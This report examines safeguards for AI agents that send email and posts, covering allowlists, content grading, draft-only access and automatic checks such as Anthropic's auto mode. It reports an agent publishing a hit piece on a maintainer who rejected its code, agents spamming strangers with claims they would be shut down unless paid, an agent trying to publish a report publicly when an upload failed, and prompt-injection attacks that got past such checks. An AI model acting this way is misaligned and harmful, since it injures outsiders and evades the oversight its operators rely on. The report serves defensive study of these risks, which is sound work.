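An allowlist names the domains or individual addresses an agent may write to, and the system refuses or holds messages to anyone else. Nylas says that most agents in regular use need only one or two domains, their own firm's and the customer's. Listing a whole domain is easy to maintain but lets the agent write to anyone at that company, including the wrong person. Listing individual addresses prevents that, but the firm has to update the list whenever the other company's staff change.

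Nylas recommends testing whether an agent picks the right recipients in a trial of at least 14 days, during which the agent writes complete emails but the software doesn't send them. Someone then checks the recipients by hand. If even one is wrong, Nylas considers the agent unready.

The agent must also be unable to edit the list. AgentMail's *How do I build a human-in-the-loop workflow?* describes an email service that rejects any message to an unlisted address, but this protection fails if the agent's access key lets it change the list. To let the agent send some messages freely and others only with approval, AgentMail suggests two inboxes. The agent can send from the first, but only to listed recipients. In the second it can only write drafts, and only a separate approval tool has the key to send them. A single inbox wouldn't work because the service also applies the list to approved drafts,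 so it would reject an email to a new customer even after a person had approved it.

A reply-only rule takes the choice of recipient away from the agent. In the version Nylas describes, the software fetches the message the agent is answering, reads its "from" and "reply-to" fields, and permits only those addresses. The agent still writes the text, but if hidden instructions in the message tell it to copy in someone else, the software leaves that address out.

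A reply-only rule blocks only some attacks. It stops the agent from forwarding the firm's supplier contracts to a third party, but the stranger who hid a request for them in a sales pitch wrote first, so he can ask for them in the reply. The sender also chooses the "reply-to" address, so an attacker who impersonates a supplier can have the answer sent somewhere else. The firm could restrict replies to addresses on an allowlist, but then the agent couldn't answer new customers without approval.

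The rules therefore hold different messages:

| Message | Hold all external messages | Hold messages to anyone not on the allowlist | Hold first contact only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice on Meta's forum | Sent | Sent | Sent |
| Thank-you email to Rob Pike | Held | Held | Held |
| Contracts sent in reply to a stranger's pitch | Held | Held | Sent |
| Reply telling a known supplier that parts are running out | Held | Sent | Sent |
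| Thank-you note to a known supplier | Held | Sent | Sent |

The allowlist column applies if the list covers colleagues and known suppliers. No rule in the table separates the last two messages, because they go to the same person. An approved address doesn't make the content safe to send. For example, a trusted supplier may be someone who shouldn't learn about a shortage.

Allowlists also don't suit agents whose job is to write to strangers, such as a sales agent looking for new customers. Nylas advises developers of such agents to drop the domain check and rely more on volume limits, human approval and monitoring for unusual recipients.

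### Do recipients have a claim of their own?

Recipients matter because of what they might do with a message, and also because they have to spend time reading it. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes iLands, a platform whose users set up agents that try to earn money online. In September 2026, these agents were emailing journalists, lawyers and academics with offers such as fact-checking an article for $20.

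Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who has written about AI consciousness, received about 40 of these emails in roughly a week. Most asked for money in some way. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that some agents said they would be shut down if they didn't get $20, and that some pretended to be children.

Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologised to Sebo and said the company had found no human orchestration behind the emails, but that "the burden on recipients is just as real". The company added an unsubscribe link and said it was considering limits on how often its agents could contact the same person.

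Willison argues that taking up a stranger's time should remain a human decision. One argument for this is that people who write to strangers spend their own time on each message, which limits how many they send and gives them a reason to consider whether a message is worth sending. An agent can write another email using almost none of its owner's time, but each recipient still has to read or at least delete it.

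Some people don't think an unwanted email matters much. In a Hacker News discussion around a comment by benatkin, one person scoffed at the idea that a thank-you note could affect someone "directly without consent" and said relatives had sent more meaningless emails. Another, davorak, replied that nobody had decided to thank Pike, so the message was spam.

Davorak has a point about thank-you notes, whose value depends largely on someone being grateful. Other messages are useful whoever sends them. If an agent notices that a small shop's website is exposing its customers' addresses, the owner would surely want to know, even if no person had checked the email. People also don't normally need permission to write to a stranger. So a right never to hear from an unsupervised agent would be too strong. More plausibly, recipients are entitled to have their interests considered before someone takes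 up their time.

Human approval doesn't guarantee that anyone has considered the recipient's interests. Marketing departments often approve unwanted email, and a manager who approves 50 sales emails may have thought only about the firm. The AI Village's requirement that a message have substantial value to the recipient comes closer, though its organisers have less to gain from sending a message than a sales department does.

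Approval also can't limit the total number of emails a person receives. If 40 owners each approved one email to Sebo, each decision might be reasonable, but Sebo would still get 40 emails. Only the platform or Sebo's email provider could see them all, so one of them has to set the limits on repeated contact. An unsubscribe link helps only after the first email has arrived, and the recipient has to do the unsubscribing.

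Recipients' interests are a good reason to require human approval for unsolicited emails but not for replies, because someone who wrote first is usually waiting for an answer.

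## Grading by persistence and content

A rule based only on the recipient treats a thank-you note and a leaked price list alike if both go to the same supplier. It also treats a phone call like an email, although the supplier can forward the email a year later and most calls leave nothing to forward. To tell such messages apart, a firm also has to grade them by persistence and content.

### What persistence measures

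Persistence covers how long a message stays available, how many people can see it, and whether its author can remove it. Common channels, from least to most persistent, compare roughly as follows:

| Channel | How long it lasts | Who can see or hear it | Can the author remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | Until the call ends, unless someone records it | The people on the line | There is usually nothing to remove |
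| Chat message | Weeks to years, depending on the settings | Members of the chat | Often, but members may have read it |
| Email | As long as any recipient keeps it | Recipients and anyone they forward it to | Rarely, once it leaves the organisation |
| Public post | Indefinitely | Anyone | From its own page, but not from copies |
| Official filing | Often permanently | Officials, and sometimes the public | Usually not, though the author can file a correction |

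The order has exceptions. Many companies record calls, and a phone agent may keep a full transcript. A chat channel with 5,000 members reaches more people than most emails, and a tax return can stay on file for years with few readers. A system should therefore look at each message as well as its channel.

Deleting a public post only stops one server from showing it. By then a web archive may have saved the page, subscribers may have received the text by email, and readers may have taken screenshots. On sites built with Git, the software most programmers use to track changes, a deleted file also stays in the site's history, where anyone can open it if the history is public. Email is no easier to take back. The "undo" button in some mail programs works by delaying the message for a few seconds, so it cannot recall a message after it has reached someone else's server.

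Persistence matters most when a message is false or unfair, because new readers keep finding it and some will believe it. It matters less for secrets, because the harm occurs as soon as an outsider learns them. A firm therefore shouldn't relax its rules about secrets just because a channel leaves no record.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, a program for running agents on one's own computer. According to Willison (2026), the dispute began when the agent submitted code for a small speed improvement that the project had labelled "Good first issue", and Shambaugh closed the request.

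In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for rejecting the agent's code. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in any new code, and the maintainers had set this task aside to help beginners join the project. Shambaugh had spent longer describing the task than it would have taken to do it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

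The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog and linked to it from the discussion of the code. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the post to 11 February, and NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* gives its title as "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post went through Shambaugh's past contributions and blamed the refusal on prejudice against AI. In a passage quoted in heise's *WTF*, the agent complained that its 36 per cent speed-up was unwelcome while Shambaugh's 25 per cent speed-up was fine.

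About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. Then the technology site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed quotes to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It retracted the article, explaining only that the story "did not meet our standards". Shambaugh reports that some readers took this to mean that the attack itself hadn't happened as described.

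The post might have reached far fewer people if Shambaugh hadn't answered it, but ignoring it would have been risky too. jmason.ie (2026) quotes him worrying about people who would find the post by searching for his name, and about how another agent would interpret it. He spent hours that day writing a rebuttal, and he was better prepared than most people would have been because he already knew how such agents worked.

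A day later the agent published an apology. Reports disagree about whether the original post stayed online. NDTV and Particle.news' *Matplotlib Maintainers Rebuff AI Agent, Lock Discussion After Bot’s Public Attack* both say it later came down, but Particle.news adds that the version saved in the site's history was still accessible. heise found the post still online after the apology, and Shambaugh also writes that it stayed up. Either way, anyone who wanted the text could still get it. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account because he wanted a public record of what had happened.

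The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. After the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to "act more professional", and they left it running for six days after the post.

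Nobody has confirmed this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. The agent published the post eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which suggests that software was doing the work but doesn't rule out an instruction at the start. The operator also shared a file describing the agent's personality. It included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but no instruction to attack anyone.

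An approval requirement would have helped only if the operator couldn't switch it off, since they had already told the agent to stop asking. It would have achieved nothing if the operator wanted the attack. But if the operator's account is true, they expected notes about bug fixes, and a mandatory review would have shown them an essay about a named volunteer. The operator also didn't need a public blog, since a private log would have kept them just as well informed without anyone else reading the essay.

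404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes a similar case, in which an agent wrote several blog posts complaining about the Wikipedia editors who had banned it.

### Five kinds of sensitive content

Secrets include passwords, access keys, unpublished prices and merger plans. Software can spot many passwords and keys by their format, but a confidential price looks like any other price. The external-messaging policy in *RePolicy* covers both, because it says an agent must not disclose credentials, secrets or other sensitive information outside the organisation without the user's explicit confirmation. For ordinary external messages, the user's original instruction can be enough.

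Personal data is harder to grade because nearly every email contains some, so a rule requiring approval for any message with a name, address or phone number would apply to almost all of them. The grader has to decide which details matter to the person they describe, and that usually depends on who will read them.

Commitments and prices can bind the principal or mislead a customer. Finding out whether anyone authorised a number is much harder than finding the number in a message. Some commitments contain no number, such as "We'll cover whatever it costs you", which could be more expensive than a 20 per cent discount. Others don't look like promises, as when Air Canada's chatbot seemed only to be explaining the airline's policy.

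The danger of legal and medical statements is that the reader will rely on them. In the study of doctors by Biro and colleagues, the reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug contained no alarming words. A grader that looks for mistakes could easily miss such a reply, but one that recognises medical advice can send it to someone qualified to check it.

Claims about named people can hurt someone outside the conversation. The attack on Shambaugh drew on his public contributions to open-source projects, so a filter for passwords and private details might well have passed it. The agent's personality file even included an instruction not to leak private information. As with medical advice, a grader can flag any message that criticises someone by name without checking whether the claim is true, and a person can then decide whether it is fair.

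### Why the same fact can be fine for one reader and not another

A list of sensitive topics can't explain why a patient's blood sugar readings may go to a doctor but not to an employer. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which she set out in 2004, does explain it. On this view, privacy doesn't mean keeping information secret. It means that information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. To describe a flow, one has to specify five things:

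- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about;
- the type of information;
- the terms on which it passes, such as "in confidence" or "because the law requires it".

Suppose an agent works for Maria, who has diabetes. If it sends her blood sugar readings to her doctor, the message fits the norms of medicine, because the sender acts for Maria, the information is health data about her, and the doctor receives it in confidence to treat her. If the agent sends the same readings to her employer to explain an absence, only the recipient and the terms have changed, but the message breaks the norms of employment. An employer normally needs to know how long Maria will be away, and perhaps to see a doctor's note, but not her readings.

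Changing any of the other elements can change the answer too. Maria may tell her manager about her diabetes, but her doctor may not without her consent. If Maria drives a bus, the licensing authority may be entitled to know that she takes insulin. If the doctor sold the readings to an insurer, the sale would break the terms on which the doctor received them.

The theory gives a reason to grade content together with its recipient. "Health data" might get a low grade when sent to Maria's doctor and a high one when sent to her manager, so a grader needs to see the address and, ideally, know why the recipient wants the information.

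It also has limits. Norms can be unclear, and people disagree about them. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers couldn't all agree on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. They may have disagreed about the terms, since a doctor treating the patient needs the name, but one giving a general opinion may not. Norms can also be bad or out of date, and Nissenbaum allows a new kind of flow to replace an old norm if it serves the purposes of the setting better.

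Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy, so it can't cover every risk in a message. An unauthorised discount reveals no personal information, and an agent can send the wrong dosage instructions to the right patient in confidence. The list of content types is still needed for such errors.

### How well models recognise sensitive content

The exercise by Seah and colleagues brought together government AI institutes from several countries. For the part on leaks and fraud, they gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. In some leak tasks, hidden instructions told the agent to send out private data. In others, the user's request was innocent but could go wrong. For example, the agent might have to post tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password, or send information to someone who shared a name with another person. To pass such a task,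 the agent had to complete it without the harmful part or ask the user what to do.

Across all tasks, the larger model passed about 46 per cent on average and the smaller one about 23 per cent. Tasks about leaks and tasks about fraud had similar pass rates, around 35 per cent.

Not all of the other 65 per cent were leaks, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't get the tools to work. In English, about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks failed during execution. Some tasks were openly malicious requests, which an agent could pass only by refusing. The exercise ran each task only once. The results are better evidence that agents handle such tasks unreliably than of how often they leak. Agents sometimes refused one task but carried out a very similar one for no clear reason, which would be a serious fault in a grader.

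Seah and colleagues also had two other models judge the recorded runs, which is closer to what a content grader does. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human assessors on 15 to 36 per cent of runs and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The models were usually more lenient than the humans. In one task, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the judging models considered the request harmless.

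The results in *RePolicy* look much better. Its safeguard model reads a recorded run, picks the relevant policies from a library and decides whether the run was safe. The paper compares it with 19 other systems on 7,369 runs from six benchmarks, using a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of unsafe runs that a system catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. *RePolicy*'s model averaged 88 out of 100 across the six benchmarks, compared with 84 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 83 for GPT-5.4.

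These averages make the systems look better than they are, because about three quarters of the runs were unsafe. I calculate from the paper's counts that a program that labeled every run unsafe would average about 80, and only three of the 19 other systems beat that. The same program would score 79 on OpenAgentSafety, the benchmark whose agents used real messaging platforms and other real tools. The final *RePolicy* model scored 63 there, and no system in the paper scored more than 72.

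The models can still tell safe runs from unsafe ones in some settings. Half the runs in the ATBench benchmark were unsafe, so calling every run unsafe would score only 67. GPT-5.4 scored 97 and *RePolicy*'s model scored 99. Because the results differ so much between the two benchmarks, a firm has good reason to test a grader on the firm's own messages before relying on it. Newer models may do better than these.

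Neither source directly tested this kind of grading. Both had models judge whole runs, so a model could see that an agent had opened a file of passwords before it wrote an email. A grader that reads only the email has less information. *RePolicy*'s model also judged runs after they had finished, whereas a grader has to decide before the message is sent.

A grader doesn't need to be very precise, though, if a false alarm only sends the message to a person. Suppose ten of 1,000 messages are bad, and a grader flags nine of them along with a tenth of the harmless ones. A person then reads 108 messages instead of 1,000, and one bad message goes out unread. The grader would be wrong in 99 of its 108 alarms, but each false alarm adds only one unnecessary review, while missing a bad message can cost thousands of dollars. Firms should therefore set a grader to flag borderline messages, which is the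 opposite of the leniency that Seah and colleagues found.

### Combining the grades

Each message now has three grades. Holding a message for approval if any grade is high, or if at least two are medium, is better than averaging the grades. In an average, a low grade for a familiar recipient could offset a high grade for a leaked password.

| Grade | Recipient | Persistence | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
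| Low | A colleague, a known contact or someone who wrote first | Leaves no record, or the sender can withdraw it | Nothing sensitive for this recipient |
| Medium | First contact with a business that invites enquiries, or the general public | Private recipients can keep it | The grader is unsure |
| High | First contact with anyone else | Anyone can find it, or it goes on an official record | Clearly one of the five types, and not something this recipient should routinely get from the agent |

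Here is how the rule treats eight messages:

| Message | Recipient | Persistence | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call to an airport to check a flight time | Medium | Low | Low | Sent |
| Thank-you email to a known supplier | Low | Medium | Low | Sent |
| Maria's readings, emailed to her doctor at the doctor's request | Low | Medium | Low | Sent |
| The same readings, emailed to her manager | Low | Medium | High | Held |
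| Email offering a customer who wrote first an unadvertised discount | Low | Medium | High | Held |
| One email asking three unfamiliar law firms for quotes | Medium | Medium | Low | Held |
| Blog post attacking a volunteer by name | Medium | High | High | Held |
| Email telling a client that Priya is "at the Royal Marsden until five" and can't meet on Thursday | Low | Medium | Low | Sent |

Software can work out the first two grades from the address and the tool, so most mistakes will be in the content grade. Of the four messages the rule holds, only the email to Maria's manager and the discount depend on that grade. The rule would hold the blog post whatever its content grade, because anyone could find it, and would hold the email to the law firms even though its text is harmless. A weak grader therefore does the most damage in private messages to people the principal already knows.

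The rule gets the last message wrong. The Royal Marsden is a London cancer hospital, so the client may conclude that Priya is being treated for cancer. She may work there or be visiting a friend, but the client can't know that, and Priya might not want anyone guessing. The client only needs to know when Priya is free. The grader saw a scheduling message with a place name and missed what the name implies.

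Many current models would probably recognise the hospital. A model that recognised it but was unsure how to grade the content would grade it medium. Together with the medium grade for email, that would be enough to hold the message. These models would have more trouble with the purchasing agent's email about the parts shortage, unless the firm had added stock levels to its list of secrets.

Holding every message with at least one medium grade would catch both emails, but the firm would again have to approve every email, because all emails have at least medium persistence. The present rule already holds some messages unnecessarily, such as a one-line "thanks for the fix" on a public code project. A firm whose agent posts many of these could let short public replies through when the grader finds nothing sensitive in them, but then a short insult would be posted if the grader missed it.

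## Safeguards that replace approval of each message

Grading lets most messages go out unread, including any that the rule misgrades, such as the email that mentioned the Royal Marsden. A firm can add safeguards for those messages without having a person approve each one. For example, it can remove the agent's ability to send messages or have a second model check each one.

### Draft-only access

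The simplest alternative is to let the agent write emails but not send them. The agent saves each email as a draft and can then continue with other work. A person reviews the drafts when convenient, makes any corrections and sends them. *HALO* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that take the initiative, rates creating a draft one level below sending an email.

Telling an agent not to send messages is weak protection, because the model can ignore the instruction and an attacker can try to override it. The restriction should be in the agent's access key, as with AgentMail's drafts-only inbox. Perera's *Human-in-the-Loop Agents* describes a demonstration in which a customer demanded a refund and the model drafted a polite note promising to look into it. The reviewer replaced the note with the actual decision and sent that instead, which a choice between "approve" and "reject" wouldn't have allowed.

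A draft also shows the reviewer what the agent will send. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a request to email a report to the user's boss, with a second address in the blind-copy field. All 15 model approvers accepted the request when they saw only the agent's description, which left out the second address, and all 15 refused when they saw the email's actual fields. People might be less consistent than these models, but they too would need to see the second address to object to it.

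Draft-only access doesn't stop an agent from reaching outsiders in other ways, such as through a browser or a shared document. It also takes about as much reading time as blanket approval, because someone still has to read every draft.

### Approving a plan or a template

A person can save reading time by approving many messages at once. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes one way to do this in a browser. In the older version of the extension's side panel, Claude lists the websites it will use and describes its approach. Once the user approves the plan, Claude carries it out alone, but still asks before sensitive actions such as downloading a file.

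A plan to "email our 40 suppliers and ask for their new price lists" specifies who will get an email and why, but not what it will say. With a template, the manager also approves the wording, with blanks for the supplier's name and the reply date that ordinary software fills in from the company's records. If the agent rewrote each email to make it more personal, the manager's approval would no longer cover the text.

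Reading one template instead of 40 emails could save the manager more than half an hour. The manager can catch a careless promise in the template before any supplier sees it, but any mistake they miss goes to all 40. The template also can't show that one record has the wrong address, or that the firm is in a legal dispute with one of the suppliers. The manager should therefore check the recipient list and read a few finished emails, preferably the least typical.

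Templates work only when messages are similar. A support agent could answer common questions with approved paragraphs, and an approved paragraph on bereavement fares might have prevented Air Canada's dispute with Moffatt. Unusual questions would need another safeguard.

### Delays, caps and notices

With a sending delay, each email waits in an outbox for a fixed time, perhaps 15 minutes, and then goes out unless someone cancels it. Unlike a message awaiting approval, a delayed email is sent even if nobody reads it, so the agent can keep working overnight, when nobody is likely to cancel anything. Even during the day, some emails would go out before anyone saw them, judging by the waits in SyFI TraceLab's logs.

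A delay is most useful for mistakes that people notice a moment too late. Gillespie was watching when the agent sent the card details to the wrong address, and a one-minute delay might have been enough to stop it. A delay would also let someone who saw the first of 30 identical bad emails cancel the other 29. Nylas recommends an off switch that the software checks before every send, so anyone can stop an agent's outgoing mail within about ten seconds while it keeps reading incoming mail.

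A volume cap limits how many bad messages can go out before someone notices. Nylas suggests a cap of five emails an hour on an agent's first day and 50 an hour once the agent has done well in a trial. The software that counts the emails should be separate from the model, so that it still works when the model misbehaves. If each bad email costs $20 and someone checks on the agent every hour, a cap of 50 limits the loss from an agent stuck in a loop to about $1,000, and a cap of five limits it to about $100. But a cap doesn't stop the first bad email, which could disclose a confidential contract.

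Notifying a person after a message is sent can't prevent the first email either, but it can keep the harm from growing. Moffatt bought the return ticket five days after the chatbot gave the wrong answer. If an Air Canada employee had read the chats the next day and corrected the mistake, Moffatt might not have relied on it for the return ticket. A notice can also prompt someone to take down a public post before many people have read it, but it does little once a secret has leaked.

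A notice for every email would soon be as tiresome as an approval request, so a daily summary that puts the riskiest messages first would probably work better. Nylas also advises logging the messages that the software blocked. A firm can use the log to estimate how often its agent writes a bad message.

### How an automatic check works

Anthropic has described its automatic check, called auto mode, in unusual detail. The company built it for Claude Code, and it now also covers some other actions. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can send email from a user's Gmail account in auto mode without asking, unless the check flags the email or the user's organisation requires approval.

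One incident inside Anthropic involved outbound communication. Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and Anthropic says it asked the user what to do next. The process has several steps:

1. A separate program scans the files, web pages and other material that Claude reads. If something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the program adds a warning.
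2. Fixed rules settle the simple cases. Claude can read files and edit the current project without a check, for example.
3. A checking model examines most other actions and gives a quick yes-or-no answer. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the model looks at the same information again and reasons about it before making a final decision.
5. If the decision is still to block, Claude receives a reason and can look for a safer way to do the task.

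The checking model receives the user's messages, Claude's proposed action and most of Claude's earlier actions. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, because Claude might lead it to a bad decision by writing, for example, that the user had "implicitly approved" the action earlier. It also doesn't receive the contents of the files and web pages that Claude read, so instructions hidden in them can't influence it directly.

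Anthropic also tried adding Claude's explanations and the results of its actions to the model's input, but the model then did worse at catching actions that went too far. With only the actions as input, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

The model needs a list of trusted places to decide what counts as external. By default, the list contains only the folder Claude is working in and the online code repositories already linked to it. Anthropic's configuration guide explains how an organisation can add its own domains, storage and services by describing them in ordinary sentences. The model treats everywhere else as a place where data could leak.

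Some rules are absolute, so the checking model should enforce them even if the user says otherwise. The built-in one forbids sending data such as code or secrets to an untrusted place. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The user can override other rules by naming the exact action. For example, Claude may overwrite a project's shared history if the user says "force-push this branch", the programmers' term for doing that, but not if the user only says "clean up the repo".

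A rule in Anthropic's current documentation blocks sensitive details in anything Claude sends to other people, unless the user has authorised those details for that recipient. The rule is close to contextual integrity.

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude asks the user to approve actions. If the user approves the next action, auto mode resumes. When Claude is running unattended, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude carries on with the rest of its work.

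### How often the check is wrong

In spring 2026, Anthropic published error rates from three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work with Claude Code, 52 real "overeager" actions in which Claude tried to help but did more than the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
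|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 actions, but it also lets more bad actions through. That may be sensible for a coding agent that runs thousands of commands. An office agent sends far fewer messages, so a firm might do better skipping the reasoning step and showing a person everything the quick answer flags. If the quick answer's false-alarm rate of 8.5 per cent held for email, an agent that sent 200 messages a week would produce about 17 false alarms a week.

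The 17 per cent figure is based on only about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and Claude overwrote the project's history, the checking model might flag this as destructive but treat the request as permission. It also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

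Consent is harder to judge than danger because the evidence is in the user's words, which are often vague. The effect of a command to delete a database is clear, but a user who said "sort it out" may not have meant to allow it. The same problem would arise with messages. If a manager told an agent to "sort things out with the customer" and the agent offered a £400 refund, the checking model could easily recognise the offer as a commitment, but it would have to guess whether the manager had authorised it. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

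OpenAI has a similar check for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the check approved 99.1 per cent of real requests and refused 90.3 per cent of synthetic overeager actions. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, most stayed inside a restricted workspace and needed no check. The check reviewed 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in only three. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled the check into approving commands, and that it isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

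### Tests by outsiders

In a two-week test with Anthropic, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic used them to improve the check. The share of all the attacks that the check missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

Some of that improvement could have come from fixes for the particular attacks Apollo had shared, but the check also improved on a separate set that Anthropic never saw. It caught about half of the attacks in that set that it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists questions that developers of such checks must still answer, including what counts as a user's authorisation and whether to block a risky change when the agent makes it or only when the agent publishes it.

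Anthropic also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, or 720 attempts per model, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded even when Anthropic's latest models ran without the check, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are a better guide to how much a check can add. Attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time without OpenAI's check and 5.8 per cent with it, so the check stopped about 70 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since updated the check.

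Willison welcomed Anthropic's figures but wanted more independent confirmation. Less than three weeks later, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the prompt injection researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that, by his account, works 80 per cent of the time. The result of 0 out of 720 therefore applies only to the attacks that Trajectory Labs tried.

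### Checking messages

These figures come mainly from coding tasks and don't measure how often a check would stop a tactless, false or over-generous email. Anthropic advises users of its browser extension to stay close, or to approve actions manually, when the work involves "messages sent as you".

A check designed like auto mode would have trouble judging the purchasing agent's email to its supplier if the rival price in it came from a confidential quote. Anthropic withholds file contents from the checking model to protect it from hidden instructions, so the model would have to check the email without the quote. Without file contents, it is harder to check whether a statement is true or whether the agent may share it.

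Giving the checking model more context can mislead it in a different way. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which an assistant held information about someone and another person asked for it. In one, Emily sends her assistant a meeting time and her ID number, and a subordinate who is entitled only to the meeting time asks for both. The assistants withheld 35.5 per cent of the private details without a check, and 47 per cent when a second model screened their outgoing emails and posts.

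The second model could read the earlier conversation, and it classed the private details as shareable because no one had blocked them from reaching the assistant. Even with the check, the assistants withheld only 19.6 per cent of the details when requesters used strategies optimised to extract them.

It worked much better to have a second model advise the assistant on what it could share before it wrote its reply. In tests by Wen and colleagues, assistants advised this way withheld 75.9 per cent of private details. After training on earlier failures, the figure rose to 94.2 per cent, and the assistants still shared about 80 per cent of what they should have. Advice can specify what to include and what to leave out, such as giving the meeting time but not the ID number, whereas a block only signals that something is wrong with the message. Wen and colleagues used small or older models, so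 newer ones may do better.

*GuardianAgentFlow* (2026) also tested a check on outgoing actions, using 453 cases from the privacy benchmark PrivacyLens. An ordinary agent leaked private information in 35 per cent of them, and an agent with both privacy instructions and the check did so in 18.5 per cent. These rates may be too high, because *PrivacyFlow* (2026) re-examined 91 cases that the same benchmark had scored as failures of a different system and found that only 47 were real. It also argues that a test of one final message doesn't reflect real use, in which an agent may carry information from one task into another.

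*AgentCIScope* (2026) tested 12 agents and found that they protected passwords and identity numbers far better than details about people's circumstances and behaviour. The mention of the Royal Marsden is a detail about someone's circumstances.

Other problems can't be found by reading the message alone. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested models on 60 risky tasks in which they couldn't see the facts needed to apply a company's policy. Each model broke the policy in at least 54. For example, a document might be fine to send to a current client but not to one whose contract ended last week, and only a check that can look up the contract would catch the mistake.

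A check on promises needs the company's records too. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a check for customer-service agents in which code works out the facts that the company's policy depends on and lists any violations before the agent changes a database. This could stop a refund that breaks the policy, but it might miss an email that only promises the refund, because the email changes nothing in the database.

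*Springdrift* (2026), a system for running agents, scores the text of each email on several features, such as tone and whether it contains internal web addresses. For each feature, it multiplies importance by the size of the problem, both rated out of five. It then adds the results and divides by the highest possible total. The system rejects any email that scores above 0.50. In a worked example with five features, an email full of internal links and technical terms scores 64 out of 125, or 0.51, so the system rejects it.

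The example doesn't include an error rate, but its scoring method could let a password through. An otherwise perfect email that contained one would score at most 25 out of 125, or 0.20. That is also below 0.30, the threshold for changing an email, so the system would need a separate rule to stop such an email.

A firm could measure the missing catch rate itself. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gives criteria for judging agents' email replies, which cover commitments beyond the agent's authority, hostile language and contradictions of known facts. The firm could have people apply these criteria to a sample of its agent's drafts, then see what share of the bad ones its automatic check stops.

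### Combining safeguards

These safeguards stop different errors, so a firm can often cover the weakness of one with another.

| Safeguard | Errors it stops | Delay | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft-only access | Any error the reader notices | Until someone sends the draft | Errors the reader misses; other routes out |
| Approved plan or template | Wrong purpose or wording | One wait per batch | Wrong details or recipients; a mistake repeated in every message |
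| Delay with cancellation | Errors someone notices in time | Minutes | Messages nobody looks at |
| Volume cap | Loops and mass mailings | None below the cap | Every bad message below the cap |
| Notice after sending | Repeats and growing harm | None | The first message's immediate harm |
| Automatic check | Errors visible in the message or the agent's actions | One or two model calls | Unclear consent; facts the check can't see |

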